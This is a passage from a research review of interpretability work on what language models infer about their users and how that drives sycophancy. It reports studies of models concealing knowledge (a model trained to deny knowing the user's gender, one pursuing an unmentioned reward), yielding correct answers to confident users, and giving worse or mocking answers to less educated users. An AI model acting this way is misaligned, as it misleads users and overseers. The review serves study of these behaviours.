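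The model must have used the hint, since it could not answer without it. But the decoder read activations from the message that contained the hint, so it may have reported that a hint was present rather than that the model relied on it. Trials in which the model ignored the hint would show which of these the decoder reports.

### Descriptions without a question

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, presents a decoder that takes no question, so its output isn't limited to what researchers thought to ask. The method trains two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns the activations at a single token into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activations from that text. Training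 rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no labels about users. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and their descriptions mentioned traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context gave clues to them.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a message written entirely in English. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, the decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already inferred that the user's first language was Russian before the user mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from replying in Russian. Across five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

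The researchers suspected faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. Such data would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. This is good evidence of an inference that the user never prompted, but the count across five conversations included any mention of Russian, so it doesn't show how often a description meant "this user is Russian" rather than "the reply will be in Russian".

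Another of their experiments concerns what a judge wants. They told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then had a user ask for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. As predicted, odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random vector, which is the comparison that the causal-use condition requires. However, the prompt stated what the judge wanted, so the model had nothing to infer, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

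### A model that acts on the user's gender and denies knowing it

A model can misreport what it believes about its user, just as the model in the hint experiment misreported where its answer came from. Researchers demonstrated this by fine-tuning language models to use the user's gender in their answers while denying that they knew it. They also trained models to conceal a secret word or a secret instruction, then gave another model various tools for uncovering each secret.

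In two of the three settings, the best methods needed no access to activations. These included writing the opening of the model's reply and letting it continue, and having the model write the user's side of the conversation. In the third setting, methods that read the model's internals worked best.

The secret-gender model shows that a system's representation of its user can affect its answers even while it denies having one. It does not show how often this happens naturally, because the researchers trained the model both to know the user's gender and to deny knowing it, and the model did not have to infer the gender from anything the user wrote. Llama-3.1-70B's poor answers to direct questions about gender are a more natural example, but they could reflect reluctance to discuss gender as easily as concealment.

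### Whether the decoder reads or guesses

A decoder is a whole language model, so it can do much more inference of its own than a linear probe can. If the activations retain a trace of the words "my husband", the decoder can work out the user's probable gender even if the original model never did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this problem for their own verbalizers, which also invent details. The descriptions of a text about Korean history, for instance, named a source the text did not mention. They think decoders that answer questions are more prone to this problem, because the question suggests an answer. If researchers ask whether a model represents its user as Russian, the decoder can make a plausible guess. When they trained such decoders, simple changes of wording raised or lowered scores by about 10%. Choi and colleagues average over several wordings and orders of the options,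 which reduces that effect but does not rule out guessing.

Guessing could also explain why Choi and colleagues' decoder matched revealed beliefs more often than the truth. The decoder began as a copy of the original model, so it would tend to draw the same stereotyped conclusions from the same clues. A fair check would be to train another copy in the same way but give it the message's text instead of the activations. They compared their decoder only with linear probes, direct questions and other versions of the decoder.

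The neuron edits are the best evidence that the decoder was not just guessing. They changed its answer while the words of the conversation stayed the same, so the decoder was responding to something in the activations that also affected the model's output. But that may have been broader than a belief about the user. The "France" neurons might represent France in general, and an infobox that stops at "country =" would then elicit "France" whether or not the model had linked France to this user.

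### Sycophancy as a motive

Choi and colleagues list sycophancy among their reasons for studying user models, and suggest that a decoder could help developers find its causes. They don't test this, and none of their experiments involves a user with a false belief that the model should correct. Huang and colleagues don't test it either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do examine a model that its creators call sycophantic, but it was trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, rather than to agree with users.

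Like the dashboard's attributes, those in the Transluce tests do not meet the content condition. Even religion, the closest of them to a belief, appears only as an affiliation to fill in. But the method is not limited to such attributes. Choi and colleagues' definition of an attribute includes "knowledge of a particular fact", and their decoder accepts questions in ordinary language. Researchers could ask the decoder which city the user thinks is the capital of Australia, steer the activations until the decoder's answer changes from Canberra to Sydney, and then see which city the model names when the user asks for the capital.

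## A compact user vector learned from real conversations

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, by a team in Munich, compresses what a language model infers about its user into a vector of 128 numbers. Researchers can read this vector with probes, or change it and put it back into the model. Nearly half of the method's training data comes from real people's chats, whereas the dashboard's probes and Transluce's decoder learned mainly from synthetic data.

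### Training the vector

Training never changes the weights of the model under study. The team first shows the model a conversation and a multiple-choice question about the user, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", and records the probability of each option. They repeat the question in at least four layouts, changing the wording and rotating the options so that every value appears under every letter. They then average the probabilities and treat the result as the model's belief about that attribute. These beliefs come from direct questions, unlike Choi and colleagues' revealed beliefs, which come from follow-up requests.

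The next step uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, processes the conversation without any question. The team takes its activations at the last token of one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and multiplies them by a matrix A to get the user vector v:

v = A · h(teacher)

The other copy, the student, receives only the question. A second matrix, B, expands the vector back to 4,096 numbers, which the team adds to the student's activations at the same layer:

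new h(student) = h(student) + B · v

The student never sees the conversation, so anything specific to this user has to reach it through the 128 numbers. Training adjusts only A and B until the student's answers match the beliefs recorded at the start. For one conversation and one attribute, the loss is

Loss = Σ b(x) · log( b(x) / s(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible values x, b(x) is the probability recorded from the model that saw the conversation, and s(x) is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It becomes large when the student gives a low probability to a value that the original model thought likely. Suppose the model is 90% sure that a user went to university. A student that answers 50% has a loss of about 0.37, and one that answers 90% has a loss of zero.

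The team trained separate matrices for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 conversations. About 27,000 were real chats from the WildChat collection. The other 31,000 were adversarial prompts, which the team added because ordinary chats rarely contain hostile or ill-intentioned users. Five of the 13 attributes are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concern how the user approaches the exchange, including their emotional state, their trust in AI and whether their intent is benign or adversarial.

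### Steering the model's answers about its user

Probes predicted the model's most probable answer almost as well from the compressed user vector as from the full activations. They scored 0.66 to 0.68 on macro-F1 with the user vector, 0.70 to 0.72 with the full activations, and 0.32 with random vectors. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives rare and common values equal weight. There was no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how well the words alone would predict the same answers.

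To steer an attribute, the team took the average user vector for each of two values, such as "male" and "female", and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations through B. They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 test cases each, and counted how often the model's answer about the user changed. For comparison, they also steered with the difference between average raw activations and with random vectors.

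| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The team excluded any steering strength at which, in more than 15% of cases, the model failed to give a usable answer. However, their definition of a flip does not specify that the new answer must be the target value, so for attributes with more than two values, a change to a different value might also count.

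The method has a large advantage over raw activations because B was trained to change the answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question that the team used to measure flips. The raw activations were not optimised for this. When the team replaced B with a random matrix and kept the same vectors, the trained matrix did better for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama. So the method can effectively change Llama's answers to questions about the user, but this may not carry over to its other answers. The evidence from ordinary requests is a few examples in which steering changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation.

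Steering was also imprecise. When the team targeted one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time. Some spillover is reasonable, since a model that infers a higher income might also infer a university education. But the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. The training data may have contributed, because adversarial prompts probably differ from ordinary chats in all four respects.

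One of the 13 attributes is directly relevant to sycophancy. It describes whether the user is seeking the truth, seeking confirmation or trying to persuade. If a model agrees with false claims because it infers that the user wants confirmation, steering this attribute should change how often it agrees. The team did not test this. Their main behavioural experiment found that changing the model's inference about a user's intent changed how often it refused harmful requests. None of the attributes is a belief about the subject of a question, so the content condition remains unmet.

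### The default user and the geometry shared across models

User vectors from different conversations are mostly alike. Their average cosine similarity to the mean vector is about 0.9 in all three models, and the team estimates that only about 20% of the representation is specific to the user. Its probes classified the mean vector as a male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral user with benign intent, though only the benign intent was predicted with high confidence.

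The team thinks this default reflects the training conversations. The questions probably contribute too, because none of them offers "can't tell" as an option, so some value has to rank first. But a model can have a default even when it is allowed to decline. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) let models answer "Black", "White" or "Unknown" when asked about a user's race. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B answered "White" for nearly all prompts without a cue, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown".

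The Munich team also compared how the three models arrange users relative to one another. They used a similarity score called CKA, which subtracts the mean vector first, so a shared default cannot raise it. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 when the team shuffled the pairing. The team then rotated one model's user vectors to align with another's and examined cases where the two models' answers about the user differed. After the rotation, the second model's probe gave the first model's answer in 53% to 54% of these cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

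This suggests that independently trained models organise information about users in similar ways, but all three sets of vectors came from the same conversations and 13 questions. A sharp contrast between ordinary chats and adversarial prompts could account for part of the similarity. The transfer test also applied a probe to the rotated vector, so it does not show that the second model's own answers would change.

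### Stated cues and natural ones

Many experiments tell the model who the user is and then look for that information in its activations. To test whether such statements produce the same representation as natural conversation, the Munich team placed statements such as "I don't have much money" before 100 everyday requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on more examples of this kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the stated cues.

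Part of the drop comes from how the probes were tested. Each value had only four phrasings, and the same four appeared in training and testing, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising the sentences. The correct answer was also what the user had said for stated cues, but the model's own multiple-choice answer for natural conversations, and the other probes had trained on those multiple-choice answers. A measure of how well the probes ranked cases fell from 1.00 to 0.66, where chance is 0.50. Probes trained on stated cues therefore learned something that carries over slightly to natural conversation.

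Neplenbroek and colleagues applied their probes to conversations with a stereotyped item in each of six rounds, which are much stronger cues than most real conversations contain. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, but indirect requests sometimes revealed their assumptions about the user. For example, when a user who had never stated their race asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

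When the stereotyped items clashed with the user's stated gender, the probes for Llama indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The probes were also not fully reliable on neutral conversations, where those for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" even though nothing suggested the user's age and "no information" was one of the classes.

Language models infer a user's demographic group less reliably from real conversations than from explicit statements. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B identified Black users 99.4% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 14.5% of the time from African American English, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations by Black users. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of cue across seven models. The models' answers differed significantly between groups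 in 20 of 24 comparisons when users stated their age, gender or race, but in only nine when the cue was conversations written by real members of those groups. An experiment that states the attribute can therefore overestimate how much a model adapts to people who never mention it.

### Identity or topic

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes to predict what real users had reported about themselves. The probes for Gemma and Llama mostly beat guessing, but their macro-F1 scores peaked at around 0.4 when they had to choose among all the groups. The Munich probes scored higher on natural conversations, but they predicted the model's answers about the user rather than the user's actual attributes.

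The same study then added questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to the end of each conversation. Even between the groups that differed most, the models changed their answers to at most two questions in 50. The topic of the earlier conversation affected their answers more. Llama recommended asking for a higher salary after a chat about luxury travel and a lower one after a chat about job hunting.

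This does not rule out a user model. Someone who plans luxury holidays is probably well off, and the model may be inferring income, which the study did not include among its demographic attributes. But it could also be carrying over words and themes without inferring anything about the person. Tonneau and colleagues found evidence for both. In seven of nine model-task combinations, the race the model inferred helped predict its answer and had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. But OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from African American English, even though the dialect produced larger differences in its answers than in any other model's.

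Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested ordinary behaviour more thoroughly than the Munich team did. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics, with and without demographic cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. For each pair, they measured how far the cues had moved the activations a at the last token, relative to their size when the model saw only the request:

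Size of shift = |a(with cues) − a(neutral)| / |a(request alone)|

Larger shifts generally came with larger changes in the recommendations. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B but was weak for White cues, which did not significantly change any of the five models' recommendations.

To test whether the activations caused the change, Yan and colleagues averaged these shifts into a direction v for each attribute and reduced the activations along it:

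new h = h − α (v · h) v

At α = 1, this removes the component along v exactly. The strongest setting, α = 5, overshoots and pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Applied to the race direction in Qwen3-8B, that setting lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by about 13 percentage points in conversations with cues to both race and age, while a random direction made almost no difference. This worked better than an earlier attempt by Neplenbroek and colleagues to steer models towards "no information", which made the models mention the stereotyped group more often.

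Like the Munich team, Yan and colleagues found it hard to change one attribute without affecting others. They ran 18 tests on conversations with two kinds of cue. Films linked to the targeted attribute became significantly rarer in seven tests, and films linked to the other attribute stayed at the same level in only three of those seven. In the clearest success, removing the gender direction in Mistral-7B cut gender-associated films by 17 points and left race-associated films almost unchanged.

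Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first infer who the user is. They never asked the models about the user, and their cues introduce a topic as well as hinting at the user's identity. A mention of Kwanzaa could lead a model to suggest films about Black families because the subjects are related. The same direction in the activations would then represent a theme of the conversation rather than a fact about the user.

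## Expertise and identity: how answers change with who is asking

Expertise allows a cleaner test than cultural cues such as Kwanzaa because researchers can keep the question and opinion the same and change only who holds the opinion.

It also helps separate two reasons for agreeing. A model that treats an opinion as evidence should give more weight to an expert's than to a beginner's, while a model that just matches the user should follow both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives helium a probability of 70% and three other options 10% each, and someone says the answer is hydrogen. If that person is right with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule gives

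Odds of hydrogen against helium = (0.10 / 0.70) × r / ((1 − r) / 3)

If the user is an expert who is right 90% of the time, the odds that the user's answer is correct are about 3.9 to 1, so the model should switch to it. If the user is a beginner who is right 40% of the time, the odds are about 0.3 to 1, and the model should stay with helium. A model that defers equally to both is probably not weighing the evidence. Deferring more to the expert would not prove that it is, since it may have learned to please people with titles.

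### A hint from a physician

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave medical licensing questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. After each question, they added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought the answer was, say, B. The suggested answer was wrong, and it was the same for all four people.

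With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. Hints had less effect with each step down in rank, and the first-year student's had almost none. The size of the fall is unclear because the researchers say they used questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, but they also report accuracy of roughly 60% without one.

They used the logit lens to find where the hint took effect. This method treats a middle layer's activations as if they were the final layer's and reads off the answer they favour. The physician's answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. In Gemma, no hint made a noticeable difference before layer 28. The models could have represented the person's rank much earlier than the layer where the preferred answer changed, in a form that the logit lens does not pick up.

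Joswin and colleagues also trained probes to read the correct answer from activations recorded without a hint. When the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected by chance. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer, but a probe that reads answer letters in late layers may just follow the letter the model is about to give. In one example, Gemma reasoned correctly that a patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

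They then tried to isolate authority as a vector by subtracting the activations under the first-year student's hint from those under the physician's. Adding this vector to a run on the same question with a lower-ranked person's hint lowered accuracy towards its level under the physician's hint. The average vector across questions had no such effect, so they argue that there is no general "trust more" direction. But at that layer the activations already favour a particular answer letter. Each question's own vector would include that preference, while averaging over questions with different hinted letters would cancel most of it out. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents authority in a general way elsewhere.

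The pattern across ranks does not look much like careful weighing of evidence either. A chief resident is already a qualified doctor, but the resident's hint shifted activations much more like the students' hints than like the physician's. The researchers describe the lower three ranks as similarly weak persuaders. Because every hint was wrong, the experiment cannot show whether deferring to physicians helps when they are right.

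### When the expert is the user

Earlier, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had found that a user's claimed expertise had a negligible effect on sycophancy. Joswin and colleagues attribute the conflict with their results to three differences in design. Their hints used recognised titles instead of descriptions of competence, matched the person's field to the question, and presented the opinion as a third person's instead of the user's.

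Wang and colleagues' own results support the last explanation. They also ran their prompts in the third person, and the share of answers that matched the wrong opinion then rose with expertise in four of their seven models:

| Model | User, beginner | User, expert | Someone else, beginner | Someone else, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
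| Mistral-7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

The other three models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, showed no consistent rise. In all seven, the opinion of a user who claimed to be a beginner changed more answers than the opinion of an expert other than the user. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models treat opinions as evidence.

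Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested the same contrast on 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points depending on whether users called themselves experts in the area, experts in another area or non-experts. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Only presenting the answer as an opinion shared by the user and the model ("we think") lowered it more, by 29 points.

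These users claimed expertise in the right area, so a mismatch of fields cannot explain why the claim made so little difference. Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found stronger effects partly because their questions were open to dispute, but licensing questions also have fixed answers. Prompt order may explain some of the difference in overall sycophancy, since Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and Joswin and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim to the end raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Professional titles remain a possible explanation, since a user who says "I am a board-certified physician" might have more influence than one who claims to be an expert. Repeating the medical experiment in the first person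 would test this.

It is sensible to ignore a user's claim to be an expert, because anyone can type it. But people rarely claim to know less than they do, so an admission of ignorance should reduce the weight of a user's opinion. It barely did in these models, although they did respond to doubt about the answer itself. The least persuasive phrasing was "I am not very sure".

Expertise seems to matter more when a user disputes an answer the model has already given. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled each model's answer 50 or 100 times before suggesting a different one. On average, the seven models, which included GPT-5.4, switched 10% to 29% of the time, depending on the subject, when all the samples had agreed, and 30% to 40% of the time when they had not. Both rates rose with the user's apparent expertise. A model that weighs evidence would yield more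 when it is uncertain, but that doesn't explain why the models so often gave up answers they had repeated every time.

### Changing the user's education from inside

These experiments all change the text of the prompt. An informal write-up, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, instead describes steering the internal representation of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, the model behind the dashboard. In each conversation, the model has correctly answered a school maths problem, and the user insists on a wrong answer without giving a reason.

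Without steering, the model adopted the wrong answer in 62% of 1,000 problems. Steering towards "college-educated" raised this to 97%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 39%. Steering equally strongly in a random direction made no difference, a control that the dashboard's own tests lacked. This is direct evidence that changing how the model represents a user attribute can change sycophantic agreement.

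After a reader objected that deferring to knowledgeable users is sensible, a follow-up tested cases where the model was wrong and the user was right. The model accepted the correction 86% of the time without steering, 99.5% when steered towards "educated" and 64% when steered the other way. Without steering, it was 24 points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Steering towards "educated" cut that gap to 2.5 points, so the model barely distinguished good corrections from bad ones, although it could have redone the arithmetic. Its replies were also shorter under this steering, which suggests that it was not rechecking.

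This result comes from one old model on one kind of problem, and the education vector may partly represent age, as the dashboard's child-like explanations suggested. The result is evidence that the model's representation of a user attribute causally affects its answers. Because the user stated the wrong answer outright, it doesn't show whether the model also represents the user's belief.

Claims of expertise may have had much less effect than steering because they hardly change the model's internal representation of the user. Wang and colleagues found that Llama's activations for beginner, intermediate and expert users largely overlapped. But this explanation is a guess, since the experiments also used different models and had the user disagree at different points.

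### Worse answers for less educated users

A user's apparent education can affect a model's answers even when the user gives no opinion. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that language models endorsed more misconceptions when a user's introduction suggested little education, a behaviour they called sandbagging. They compared only "very educated" and "very uneducated" users, did not test publicly available models and did not report how accurate the models were when users gave no introduction.

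Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara filled some of these gaps in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026, first released in 2024). They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B by placing short biographies before 1,000 science questions and 817 questions that target common misconceptions.

In one comparison, the biographies differed only in education and country. Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography. Its accuracy was 94.1% for a highly educated American and 91.7% for a less educated one, but 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama's accuracy fell for all four users, and it fell more for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so low education cannot explain its results.

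Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as incorrect answers. It refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in about 44% of them.

These users stated no beliefs, so the model had none to copy. A human simulator would answer with the user's probable beliefs, which would lower accuracy on questions about common misconceptions. But a refusal doesn't express a user's belief, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers matched what people with similar backgrounds would say. Comparing the model's errors with real people's answers would be a better test of whether the model infers users' beliefs than accuracy alone.

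All three models date from 2024, and the newer evidence is indirect. Seo and colleagues included recent open models in their tests and found that calling oneself a non-expert had little effect. But every user in that comparison also gave an opinion, and none described their schooling.

### Recognised people

In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models treat particular people differently. They ran experiments in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which includes the email address of the user's account in the model's context. They supplied an email address, a name and a short professional background for each of 280 identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and another quarter had invented names but the same affiliations as the first group. The rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of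 the public.

In four tasks unrelated to the user, Claude had to choose an action in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an assistant's answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful. Compared with ordinary users, famous AI figures lowered its confidence in its own behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving problems by 1.5 percentage points, and its grades by 0.11 points out of 10. People with invented names at the same organisations caused smaller shifts in the same direction, so affiliation accounts for some of the effect.

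Differences between people are larger than the averages show. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, but 14 points more likely to do so for the linguist Emily Bender. Expertise alone would not produce opposite effects for two experts. The researchers stress that these results describe how the model responds to a name, not how the person behaves.

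The researchers then compared Askell with invented users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered the confidence of 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But when they ran all the identities on one of the other models, GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th for the overall size of the effect, and Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first.

In the main experiment, a language model judge found that Claude mentioned the user in its reasoning, the text a model can write before answering, in only 0.84% of the trials the judge checked. But when the background said that an otherwise unknown user tested Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 3.8 points, and for some of these users it mentioned their identity in 25% of its responses. With reasoning switched off, the fall shrank to 1.7 points, 45% of its original size, while famous AI figures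 kept 80% to 83% of their effect. The effect of stated expertise thus seems to depend more than the effect of fame on the model reasoning explicitly about who the user is. This may also help explain why stated expertise had so little effect on Wang and colleagues' models, which had to answer with a single letter.

Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results cannot show what the models represented about these people. The user never stated a false opinion in any of the tasks, so the shifts are not evidence of sycophantic agreement. In small pilots, identity had no clear effect on more objective tasks, where Claude already scored close to the maximum.

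Claude's confidence could still be falling because it infers what the user believes. A safety researcher probably doubts a model's predictions of its own behaviour, and Claude might be giving the answer that such a person would consider right. Or it might be more cautious with anyone who studies AI. The results fit general caution better. Most dilemmas kept their relative order when the user changed, and only 13 of the 100 moved significantly up or down the ranking. If Claude were working out what each person would believe about each dilemma, more of them should have moved. The 280 identities also include ten venture capitalists and technology optimists, who probably trust AI more, so Claude should be more confident with them if it is following its users' beliefs.

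## What the model assumes the user wants

Someone who asks "am I in the wrong?" may want a verdict or comfort, and a chatbot that assumes they want comfort will tend to say no. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) argue that assumptions like this cause much of the social sycophancy in language models. They tested whether changing what a model infers about a user's wants makes it more or less sycophantic, which the Munich team had not done. They use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that a model holds beliefs as a person does.

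### Asking a model about its user

The model answers questions about the user in two formats, both before it replies to the user's message. In the open-ended format, it gives its three most likely guesses about the user, each with a name, a description and a probability. One message came from a driver who parks in supermarket spaces reserved for expectant mothers. The driver admits to probably being in the wrong, but asks whether it is really a big deal. GPT-4o's first guess (50%) was that the user found reserved parking annoying. Its second (30%) was that the user "knows they may be in the wrong but seeks validation or reassurance".

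In the structured version, the model scores nine assumptions from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues expected six to promote sycophancy: that the user is seeking validation, emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging; that the user is right; and that the user knows more about the situation than the model. They expected the other three to reduce it: that the user is seeking objectivity, information or practical help.

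The messages came from six sources. Three were personal: 3,027 requests for advice, 800 messages about conflicts with other people, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, all by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The others were 7,283 trivia prompts, a set of questions containing false beliefs about cancer (Cancer-Myth), and ordinary chats from WildChat. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the three smallest could not reliably produce the required format.

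"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended answers about personal messages, where it appeared in 12% to 16% of them. The structured scores show the same pattern, averaged here over models:

| Message | User seeks validation | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Forum post by someone in the wrong | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Trivia question alone | 0.16 | 0.42 |
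| Trivia question, user suggests the right answer | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Trivia question, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Human annotators agreed moderately with these assumptions. When they chose between a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses about a user, they picked the first more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the structured scores, the three strongest models ranked messages in the same order as annotators about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

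The models' assumptions were also related to their replies. The more a model assumed the user wanted emotional support, the more emotional validation it gave (a correlation of 0.62).

### Steering along an assumption

To test for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of each message. Each probe was trained to predict the score that one model gave for one assumption. The scores came from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B, plus Llama-8B for the probes on the smaller model only. There were 63 probes in total.

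On held-out messages, the probes explained an average of 64% of the variance in the scores for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one. A probe could do well just by distinguishing family quarrels from trivia questions, so the researchers also measured how well the probes separated high from low scores within each source. The probes still performed far better than chance. Probes trained only on the advice requests did slightly worse but also worked on the other sources.

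Another check added a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", or its opposite, to the same message. All but two probes scored the first version significantly higher. But the added sentence names the assumption, so a probe could be responding to the words rather than to what the model assumes.

The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions at strengths from −4 to 4. A language model graded the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness (vague suggestions instead of clear advice) and framing (accepting the user's premise without question).

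Emotional validation responded most consistently to steering, rising significantly with steering strength for 35 of the 42 probes in the group expected to promote sycophancy. It rose at every step with all seven emotional-support probes. Steering towards "seeking information" lowered it in all seven cases. These correlations measure how steadily the replies changed, but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues plot the size of the changes but don't give numbers.

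The results for framing were weaker, although framing is the closest of the three to endorsing a false belief. Steering towards "seeking validation" never significantly increased framing. Steering towards "the user is right" significantly increased it for three of seven probes, and steering towards "seeking information" reduced it for six of seven, though the overall difference was small. A model that assumes its user wants validation may therefore become warmer without accepting more of what the user says.

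Steering the model towards assuming the user is "seeking objectivity" mostly made its replies more indirect, the opposite of the expected effect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated, and therefore more direct.

Steering within this range did little general damage, lowering a reward model's scores for the replies by about 10% at most. When the researchers instead steered with probes trained directly on sycophancy ratings, the scores fell by more than 50% in the worst case. They infer that assumptions are an intermediate step that leads to sycophancy. But the larger drop could also mean that the sycophancy probes found a poorer direction.

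Cheng and colleagues do not report a control that steers with a random vector of the same size. General disruption is unlikely to explain the main result, since steering in opposite directions had opposite effects on emotional validation. But a random vector might also make replies warmer in one direction and colder in the other, so the missing control still matters.

It is also unclear whether steering removes only undeserved support. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined steering directions computed from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. The model represented sycophantic and factually appropriate agreement differently, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Steering away from "seeking validation" might likewise make a model colder to people who deserve support, and tests that use forum posts by people in the wrong cannot detect this.

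### Little effect on factual agreement

The same vectors had much less effect on factual answers. Cheng and colleagues measured how far accuracy on trivia questions dropped when the user suggested a wrong answer, and most of the vectors had no significant effect on that drop. The exception was "seeking objectivity", which made the drop larger. Steering towards a user who wants an objective answer therefore made the model give in to false suggestions more often, and it also made the model worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer.

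Cheng and colleagues suggest that steering cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, and that their automatic scoring of the trivia answers introduced errors. A lack of knowledge could explain the cancer results, since correcting those beliefs takes specialist knowledge. It is a less convincing explanation for the trivia results, where the measure concerns questions the model answers correctly before the user speaks and incorrectly afterwards.

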